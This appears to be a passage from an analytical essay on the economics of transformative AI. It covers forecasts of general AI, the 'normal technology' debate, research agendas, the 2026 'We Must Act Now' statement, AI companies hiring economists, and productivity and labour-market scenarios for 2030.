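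The direction of these changes is more informative than any of the dates, because a median that moved thirty years in about four years could easily move again. The forecasts also refer to different things, since the Metaculus question includes physical tasks and Amodei's definition doesn't require a body. Still, ignoring general AI was reasonable for an economist starting a ten-year research project in 2020 but no longer reasonable by late 2024.

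Experience with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, supports part of the premise. In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen of its agents had built an operating system for about $917 in computing fees, with no human corrections during the final run. The instructions ran to many thousands of lines, and simple operating systems are a common student project, so the agents had many examples to learn from. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter that is generally sceptical of rapid economic change, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that Google had not released the code or logs outsiders would need to check its account. Google also left unclear whether the final run had needed manual restarts or fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Working alone for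 long periods is one of the abilities on Amodei's list, but the project is weaker evidence for another, original work at the level of the best people.

AI's abilities also differ between kinds of work, so the premise is much more plausible for an accountant's work than for a plumber's. In late 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was 2035, three years later than for general AI. Progress tends to be fastest where a system can practise quickly and safely. AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to practise on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Research is also limited by the speed of physical experiments, since even a very capable AI would have to wait for cells to grow.

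### The case for assuming the machines exist

In the introduction to the TAI volume, Agrawal and colleagues accept that both the date and the feasibility of transformative AI are very uncertain, but argue that a scenario with "non-zero probability" deserves rigorous analysis if it could transform the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in the 2024 draft that institutions change slowly, so economists who wait until the machines exist may have no time to design a response.

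Assuming machines that can do most cognitive work is worthwhile only if they are likely enough to matter and the research could improve a decision. A probability above zero is not enough, since that is also true of an asteroid strike. Even a 10 percent chance within ten years would probably be enough for a government whose tax system depends on wages and takes a decade to reform. The assumption also lets economists who disagree about the odds check the same reasoning. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can agree on whether the paralegals lose their jobs in the law firm example.

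The main danger of this approach is that readers forget it rests on an assumption. Sixteen studies that share the assumption can make it seem better supported than it is, although none of them provides evidence for it.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case against inferring the effects of powerful AI directly from its abilities. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because a new ability affects it only after people have built products, decided to use them and reorganised their work.

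Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty cases where organisations used software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and made decisions about them based on the predictions. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety. One complex model that reached hospitals was a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

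Adoption also looks slower when researchers measure how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor think tests of ability mislead people about how much AI will change work. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which rewards memorised knowledge. Preparing a legal filing is harder to test because it has no single correct answer, but automating it would change the profession far more. Forecasts can have the same flaw. Metaculus forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

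Reliability is a particular problem for the conditional method, because an author can assume it. If the software in the insurance office could do all ten tasks and got each one right 98 percent of the time, about 18 percent of claims would still contain a mistake. The office would have to pay clerks to find those mistakes. In *Genius on Demand*, machine geniuses always give the exact answer, so nobody has to check their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to be this kind of checking and specifying what AI should do. They compare this to factories, where many people now monitor machines instead of making things by hand.

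The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster change, has replied to these arguments in detail in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot today. In one study, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

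These figures show that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. But they count anyone who uses it at all, so AI use may still take up only a small share of working hours. The AI Futures Project responds that hours are a poor measure, because one short session could change an important decision. This is true, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still has to see the patient. Such informal use can improve decisions quickly without displacing many workers, which is the effect *Genius on Demand* describes.

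The reply is more persuasive about AI companies. They are expert users, face little regulation and have strong reasons to use their newest models immediately. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up these companies' research until it produces systems that can overcome many of the other obstacles. It also sees no reason to assume AI will always learn slowly. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might need far less practice than today's self-driving cars did. But the project acknowledges that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories.

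In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that faster research would not overturn their view, even if AI began to improve itself, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI. In May 2026, they noted that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the labour market. Thompson cited average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures count against claims that mass displacement had already begun. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of AI that can do most cognitive work, since both sides expect those effects to come later.

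Most of the dispute is therefore about how long the short run lasts. *Genius on Demand* describes a short run and a long run but gives no dates, and a 30-year-old paralegal would want to know whether the long run begins in five years or forty. The conditional method allows an author to add delays, errors or legal limits to the premise. Amodei's essay includes several such constraints, such as missing data, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, and says the key question is how fast and in what order this happens.

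## The nine challenges of the 2025 agenda set against the questions of 2019

The speed of the change is only one of the questions in the 2025 agenda. The November 2024 draft had sixteen numbered questions under eight headings, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated the transition to transformative AI as an aspect of them all. In the final version, they made the transition a ninth challenge and replaced geopolitics with "geoeconomics". For each challenge, the table below gives one central question from the draft, simplified, and the closest of the 2019 volume's four themes.

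| Challenge | A central question | Closest theme in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | If labour no longer limits output, what will: energy, computing power or raw materials? | Growth, jobs and inequality |
| Innovation | How much of scientific discovery can AI automate, and which steps will stay slow? | General-purpose technology |
| Income distribution | Which jobs remain if machines can do nearly all cognitive tasks? | Growth, jobs and inequality |
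| Decision-making power | Will a few companies or countries end up making most economic decisions? | Regulation |
| Geoeconomics | Which countries will gain most, and what can the others do? | Regulation, which included a chapter on trade |
| Information flows | Will AI spread more truth or more misinformation? | None |
| Safety risks | When is faster growth worth a risk of human extinction? | None |
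| Human well-being | How can people keep a sense of purpose if nobody needs their work? | Growth, jobs and inequality, which included a chapter on meaning |
| Transition dynamics | How can societies replace their institutions while the economy is changing quickly and unevenly? | General-purpose technology |

The fourth theme of 2019, how AI would change economics itself, matches none of the nine challenges. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cover part of it in a section on research methods.

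### From the margin to the centre

Most of the old questions survive in some form, but the assumptions behind them have changed.

| Theme in 2019 | Assumption that changed | New questions | Questions kept in new words | Questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | AI was a tool for inventors, and may now be the inventor | Can AI connect separate scientific fields? | Why do the benefits take time to appear? | No major ones |
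| Growth, jobs and inequality | Most authors expected people to keep some tasks, and they may now keep very few | Will computing power become the scarce input? | Who loses work, who gains, and what do people live for? | No major ones |
| Regulation | Governments would supervise AI products, and AI may now change who holds power | Extinction risk, military rivalry, AI-made misinformation | Monopoly and trade | Consumer privacy, liability for accidents |
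| Economics itself | Economists would use AI to analyse data, and AI may now stand in for the people they study | Can simulated economies test policies? | How can economists get better data on tasks? | How will economists' own jobs change? |

The largest change is in regulation. The 2019 chapters on privacy and on legal liability for robots treated AI as one more industry for governments to supervise, whereas the draft agenda leaves open whether governments will stay in charge. Dropping liability from the agenda may have been a mistake, since the rules on who pays for an AI system's errors could affect how many jobs survive, as Garicano's example of radiology suggests.

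Methods have also become more ambitious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest filling a simulated economy with thousands or even millions of AI agents that imitate people, then testing policies on them as in a randomised trial. This would be fast and cheap, but developers train such agents on text by people living in today's economy. It is hard to see how the agents could show what people would do once machines had taken over most work.

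The comparison supports only part of the editors' claim that the question has moved from whether AI would matter to how to manage a transformation. The NBER's summary of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* already mentions the possible consequences of a "still-hypothetical artificial general intelligence", and two chapters explored them. Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out when automation could cause runaway growth, and Korinek and Stiglitz considered machines that fully replace workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite both chapters in the draft, under growth and income distribution.

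Four of those five economists have since written for the TAI volume, each in a different study. Benjamin Jones writes about bottlenecks in research, Chad Jones about catastrophic risk, Korinek about taxation and Stiglitz about information. A quarter of the new volume's studies therefore involve economists who wrote two chapters of the 2019 volume. The scenario those chapters treated as an extreme case became the assigned subject of all sixteen studies. The editors are right that the emphasis changed, but the ideas about growth and wages are older than their claim suggests. Catastrophic risk and the quality of information are newer topics, since no chapter of the 2019 volume was mainly about either.

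Geoeconomics has many questions but little research so far. The draft's questions include whether autonomous weapons would deter wars or make them more likely, how emerging economies could keep their place in world trade, and how to stop countries from competing to have the loosest rules. None of the sixteen studies is mainly about these problems, although Athey and Scott Morton examine countries that import AI from foreign monopolies. By contrast, five of the studies concern markets, firms and who makes economic decisions.

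### Other agendas

Two months before the draft appeared, Korinek (2024) published his own list of eight challenges in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, written for a conference of the International Monetary Fund and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. He assumed that AGI would arrive in the foreseeable future and that robots able to do any physical work would follow soon after. The challenges are inequality, education, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, antitrust, intellectual property, the environment and global AI governance.

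The nine challenges have no separate heading for education, macroeconomic policy, intellectual property or the environment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention these at the end of the draft as areas where policy may have to change. Korinek's list has no separate heading for innovation, information or catastrophic risk, but it is more useful to officials because it follows the way governments divide up their work. A central banker, for example, would find a section on how total demand and monetary policy change when wages matter less.

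The second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford essay series, covers more of the international questions. Wladawsky-Berger lists the agenda's three authors among the volume's five editors. According to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025), four RAND researchers use game theory to look for ways out of the race between the United States and China. Anna Yelizarova proposes a "global dividend" that would share the gains from AI across borders. Several of the 21 essays are by people in the industry, including OpenAI's chief financial officer and the chief of staff at Anthropic.

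Unlike the TAI volume, these essays also propose policies. Agrawal and colleagues explain in their introduction to the volume that its last part offers policy frameworks but no recommendations, because NBER guidelines prohibit them. The restriction is awkward for a volume about managing a transition. Korinek and Lockwood cannot advise a government to adopt a particular tax on AI systems, but they can calculate the best one for a given set of aims, and readers with other aims can redo the calculation.

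Economists can publish their advice elsewhere. At least five of the sixteen studies have an author who also wrote for the *Digitalist Papers*. Agrawal and Gans, for example, argue there that temporary exemptions from rules, known as regulatory holidays, may help organisations adapt.

A 2026 essay, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, starts from dangers instead of economic topics. It recommends that every researcher in the field ask, "Which risk is my research addressing and how?" An economist studying wages, for example, would have to explain which harm the study could help prevent. This is a useful test because the nine challenges are broad enough to include almost any paper on AI. But a researcher who applied it strictly might neglect work with many possible uses, such as better productivity statistics or research on how to spread the benefits of AI faster.

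### "We Must Act Now"

The July 2026 statement reduced the agenda to three short paragraphs. The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They name risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. They argue that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and build institutions "to steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

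More than 200 people signed at first, and nearly 2,000 had signed two days later, according to Axios (2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

Axios attributes this breadth to the text's vagueness, so a signature is weak evidence that someone expects machines to do most cognitive work. Daron Acemoglu, one of the Nobel laureates who signed, has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That would be a serious disruption, but far from the premise of the Stanford conference.

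Critics objected most to the word "steer". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution wrote that he was glad no policymaker had steered the development of the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that inventors cannot know whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Smith also did not want his name associated with policies the organisers had yet to specify.

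Acemoglu has said that he helped revise the statement before signing it, and Smith suspects that Acemoglu wrote the words about steering. He may have, but the organisers already shared the idea. The 2024 draft identifies steering AI as a research topic and cites earlier papers on it by Brynjolfsson and by Korinek and Stiglitz.

The statement turned this research question into a demand before anyone had answered it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said his team wanted to test whether the company could direct its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Directing it that way would be especially hard under the conference's premise, because machines that outperform people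 at every cognitive task may need little human help.

Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for fifteen years, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objects to building new institutions before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. His rewrite of the letter keeps the call for research but replaces steering with the ability to respond quickly when problems appear.

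Korinek responds to this kind of argument that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years (quoted in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*, 2026). If he is right, governments that wait for clear evidence will have to legislate much faster than they usually do. If the change takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, McAfee's approach has little downside and avoids rules that later prove harmful.

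### Who pays and who employs the researchers

AI companies fund part of this research and employ a growing number of the people who do it. The NBER initiative behind the Stanford conference receives money from Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, as Agrawal and colleagues state in their introduction. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, funded the 2024 draft and gets some of its money from industry.

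The editors also have personal interests in the field. In disclosures on the NBER website, Agrawal reports income from consulting and speaking, shares in technology companies, and board seats at Genpact and Sanctuary. Brynjolfsson reports that he was paid for some of his more than 400 talks. He and McAfee founded Workhelix, a company that helps organisations understand how AI is changing them.

Korinek has the closest ties to an AI developer. In June 2025, three months before the conference, he joined a ten-member council that advises Anthropic on the economic effects of AI. His role was to guide research and comment on the company's own impact studies (Hendrick 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). By September 2026 he was leading research on transformative AI at Anthropic while still co-directing the University of Virginia's initiative on the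 subject (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*).

Chad Jones also joined Anthropic in 2026. Aaron Chatterji, who co-wrote the TAI volume's study of how firms reorganise, is OpenAI's chief economist. At least three of the sixteen studies therefore have an author who now works for an AI developer.

*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) describes several ways such ties could distort research. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, said that most people on his former office floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, so the prospect of a job may influence researchers who never take one. Brad Carson, who chairs an Anthropic-backed political group, said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so his claim is hard to check.

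Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research team, made a different criticism, that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future in which AI replaces every worker and pay too little attention to other effects, such as worse jobs. The 2024 draft has a similar gap, with many questions about wages, unemployment and purpose but hardly any about what the remaining jobs would be like.

The companies reply that they give the public information it would otherwise lack. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, said its research produces better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on workers, expected the newly hired economists to press for the release of more data. She also warned that the public would lose out if those economists could no longer speak freely.

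The agenda covers monopoly, the taxation of AI-generated wealth and the case for halting development, so industry money has not kept unwelcome subjects off it. Bias in the premise is more plausible, because the premise came from Amodei, whose company gains from high expectations of AI. The risk of bias also depends on whether outsiders can check the research. They can check the algebra in Korinek's or Jones's models, whoever employs the two economists, but not a finding based on chat records that only the company can see.

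## From savings on tasks to GDP and jobs by 2030

Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ more than tenfold, but many of them come from the same formula, which multiplies four numbers. Sceptics and believers mostly disagree about the values of those numbers. Predicting wages and jobs from productivity requires further assumptions, some of which matter as much as anything about AI itself.

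### From one task to the whole economy

Suppose a task accounts for 2 percent of all spending in an economy, and AI lowers its cost by 10 percent. Producing the same goods then takes 0.2 percent less labour and capital. If the freed labour and capital are used elsewhere, the economy can produce about 0.2 percent more with the same resources, which is a 0.2 percent rise in TFP. Under Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, the rise in TFP from small changes is the sum of the savings on each task, with each saving multiplied by that task's share of total spending.

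The theorem assumes an efficient economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output. Using it does not require knowing the elasticity of substitution, which largely determined the answer in the earlier example of software that increased output of four of ten tasks a hundredfold. Firms have already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks, so changing it slightly saves them almost nothing extra. When savings are large, changes in the mix matter and the theorem is only an approximation.

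AI mainly affects tasks that people do, and pay for those tasks is only part of total spending. The theorem then becomes

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks affected × share of those done with AI × saving per task

Each task counts in proportion to what employers pay for it. In the insurance office, where clerks' pay was originally the only cost, software at $20 a task gives 1 × 0.4 × 1 × ⅓, or 13 percent, close to the 15 percent in the table. Whether AI replaces the clerk or helps the clerk work faster matters greatly to the clerk, but the formula has no term for it, so the same saving raises TFP equally in both cases.

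### Two estimates from 2024

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first released in 2024, used this method to estimate AI's effect over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) soon repeated the calculation with different inputs. The comparison below comes from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center that also lets readers enter their own numbers.

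| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving on them | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

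The first input contributes most to the gap. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could greatly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that work requires and found that about 60 percent of work in the United States is exposed to AI. That study gives a share of tasks, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share of GDP would be similar.

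Acemoglu based the second input on a finding that, at current costs, US firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of the tasks computer vision could do. Aghion and Bunel object that this figure stays the same for ten years only if AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, the share reaches about 50 percent. They have the better argument here, but putting 50 percent into Acemoglu's calculation and changing nothing else raises his estimate only to about 0.14 points a year.

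The savings come from studies of individual workers. Acemoglu averaged the results of two, one on customer service staff and one on analysts. Aghion and Bunel added a third, which found a 56 percent gain for programmers. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow. Across all the inputs Aghion and Bunel considered reasonable, their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

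They also tried a second method, which doesn't use tasks. European labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread in the 1920s, and US growth rose by 0.8 points in the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI matches either technology, it will raise annual productivity growth by between 0.8 and 1.3 points for a while. This method has to assume that AI will be equally important, because nothing in the history of electricity shows that it will be.

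Both papers predate today's models. Their evidence on savings comes from 2023 studies of a customer service assistant, ChatGPT and an early coding tool, published before AI agents could carry out long projects alone. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI will do less than 5 percent of tasks after ten years. By 2026 he expected it to displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade, so he would presumably choose higher inputs now. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains separately for 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, which is above Aghion and Bunel's central figure.

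### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anthropic's internal think tank published a larger model built around the same formula. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces the US economy to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI can take over or speed up some of their tasks. The model assumes AI affects no tasks in other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. This division is crude because it puts whole occupational categories in one group or the other. Nurses, for example, count as cognitive workers, even though Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, lists nursing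 among the less exposed jobs that displaced programmers might move into.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same saving as a fall in cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's tasks that it does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
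| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

With a labour share of 60 percent, the first three rows give the gain in TFP:

Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.007

Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144

The full model gives 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent, so the approximation is good except in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one half, so as AI makes some tasks very cheap, those tasks shrink as a share of spending and further savings on them have less effect.

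These inputs overlap with the older ones more than you would expect from the scenarios' names. In the modest scenario AI does 4 percent of tasks, about the same as Acemoglu's inputs imply. In the extreme scenario it does 30 percent, as Aghion and Bunel's central inputs also imply. The definitions do not match exactly, but the extreme scenario differs from Aghion and Bunel's inputs mainly because it has a larger saving per task and reaches 30 percent by 2030 instead of after ten years.

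Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. This share would have to grow very fast, rising more than eightfold in three and a half years to reach the substantial scenario and about twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

The scenarios also raise all inputs together, although abilities and adoption could easily diverge. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects the technology to improve very quickly but to spread more slowly than most people assume (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Combining the extreme scenario's abilities and savings with the modest scenario's adoption gives a TFP gain of about 5 percent (0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80), roughly a third of the extreme figure.

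The results below compare each scenario with an economy that has no AI and grows by 2 percent a year.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Capital stock, relative to no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
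| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario amounts to about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Only the extreme scenario would meet the 2025 agenda's threshold for TFP growth, but its GDP growth is about half of the 30 percent in the stricter definition.

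Most of the TFP gains come late in the six-year period, and almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. The MIT Stone Center converts the gains into averages of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year, which makes the substantial scenario look more cautious than Aghion and Bunel's estimate. In the final year, however, AI adds 1.3 points to TFP growth in the substantial scenario and 6.3 points in the extreme one.

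### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because the capital stock also grows. When a firm automates a task with software, it needs computers instead of an employee. This increases the demand for capital and raises its return, so investors supply more.

The growth accounting formula from the first section shows how much this adds. In the substantial scenario, TFP contributes about 3 percentage points. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger and capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra capital contributes between 5 and 6 points. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point, which leaves a total close to the 8.3 percent in the table.

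How much capital investors supply also determines what happens to wages. A gain in TFP has to go to someone, either through higher wages or through a higher price for renting capital:

TFP gain ≈ (labour share × rise in wages) + (capital share × rise in the rental price of capital)

In the substantial scenario, the average wage rises by only about 2 percent because the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, which absorbs well over half of the TFP gain. If the rental price stayed the same, the average wage would rise by about 5.5 percent.

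Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. They also test other values for this response.

| Rise in capital per 1% rise in its rental price | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
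| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Whether the average worker gains or loses from AI therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured for AI. The value of 3 is half of an estimate by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, but that estimate is for an economy that takes decades to adjust. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than a value of 3 implies. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing hardware, which companies can build within a year or two and finance from all over the world.

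A rough calculation suggests that 3 is too high for the extreme scenario. The model starts with capital worth about three and a half years of GDP. A capital stock 56 percent larger in 2030 would require roughly $65 trillion of machines, buildings and computers on top of ordinary investment, or about half of everything the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030. Foreign lenders could help pay for it, but somebody would still have to build it. With less capital, both GDP and wages would be lower than in the main results.

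### Why cognitive wages fall and other wages rise

In the substantial scenario, AI takes on 12 percent of tasks and fully automates three quarters of them, so people lose 9 percent of their tasks. New tasks offset a quarter of this loss, leaving a net loss of just under 7 percent. The labour share falls by about the same proportion, from 60 to 56 percent. Two smaller effects roughly cancel out. People's remaining tasks take a larger share of spending because they are hard to do without, but capital also takes a larger share as it gets more expensive.

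All these lost tasks belong to cognitive workers. Employers also need fewer cognitive workers for tasks that AI only helps with, because demand for a task grows by just half as much as its cost falls. But demand for everything else rises as the economy gets richer. For example, if architects can design buildings faster, developers may start more projects and need more construction workers.

Wages in the two groups would stay equal if people could change occupations freely. In the substantial scenario, equal wages would require about 7 percent more workers in other occupations in 2030 than in mid-2026, according to the model's formula. Those occupations get only 4.6 percent more, so employers there bid up wages while too many people compete for cognitive jobs.

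Changing occupations is slow even in normal times. Of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job, only 19 percent find one outside cognitive work. Managers and professionals make this move less often than sales and office workers, 10 percent of the time compared with 28 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that moving will be harder for people whom AI displaces, partly because so many will be searching at once. In the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026).

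Cognitive workers can lose pay or jobs, depending on how quickly wages adjust. The main results assume that cognitive wages close half of the gap to their market-clearing level each year. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages closed only a tenth of the gap each year, they would be slightly higher than without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24 percent. The assumption of one half is a compromise between evidence on people who keep their jobs, which suggests slow adjustment, and evidence on new hires, which suggests fast adjustment.

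Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers get 45 percent of a GDP that is about a third larger. All of the gain goes to the owners of capital, so how to share it becomes a question for tax policy. But more powerful AI is not always worse for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they replace people without saving much. If software did four of the insurance office's tasks at $29 each, the clerks would lose $120 in pay on every claim and the office would save $4.

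Korinek and colleagues describe a case of this kind in a footnote. AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it does 90 percent of its tasks outright and creates no new ones. Displaced workers find it as hard to move as in the extreme scenario, and capital is slow to respond. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Workers as a group do worse than in the extreme scenario, where AI saves much more on each task.

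The model does not address whether demand for cognitive work might grow. Some economists who commented on a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. With an elasticity of one half, some shrinkage is inevitable, but published estimates range from below one to above one. If the value is above one, cheaper legal advice could attract enough new clients that AI tools that only assist lawyers would raise the demand for lawyers. Garicano's example of radiologists shows that an exposed occupation can prosper for years, although one occupation is weak evidence about the average.

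### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. Twenty-four percent thought it could already build and maintain a working software product. Just over half expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, while 40 percent thought it never would.

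In the median answers, AI would be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. About half of that use would be automation, and AI would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. A worker who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

Korinek and colleagues estimated GDP and unemployment by running the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five survey questions about 2030. The respondents did not forecast either figure themselves. The median results were GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. But opinions varied widely, and the middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent above that path.

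The match with the substantial scenario depends heavily on how the researchers converted answers into inputs. They counted six of eight tasks as 71 percent of all cognitive work, but the median person in a cognitive occupation said AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their own working hours. Using 27 percent with the other median answers would cut the TFP gain from about 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent. The model may also understate the time savings people expect by 2030, because it bases them on answers about tasks that suit today's AI.

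### Where the model stops

Nolan points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. Lost wages therefore cannot reduce spending in the model. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where the total pay of cognitive workers is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI. Many of them would postpone buying homes and cars, which would eliminate jobs in the occupations they are supposed to move into. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would raise spending while construction lasted. The net effect on GDP could be positive or negative, but leaving out these changes in demand makes the unemployment figure of 11.9 percent look more precise than it is.

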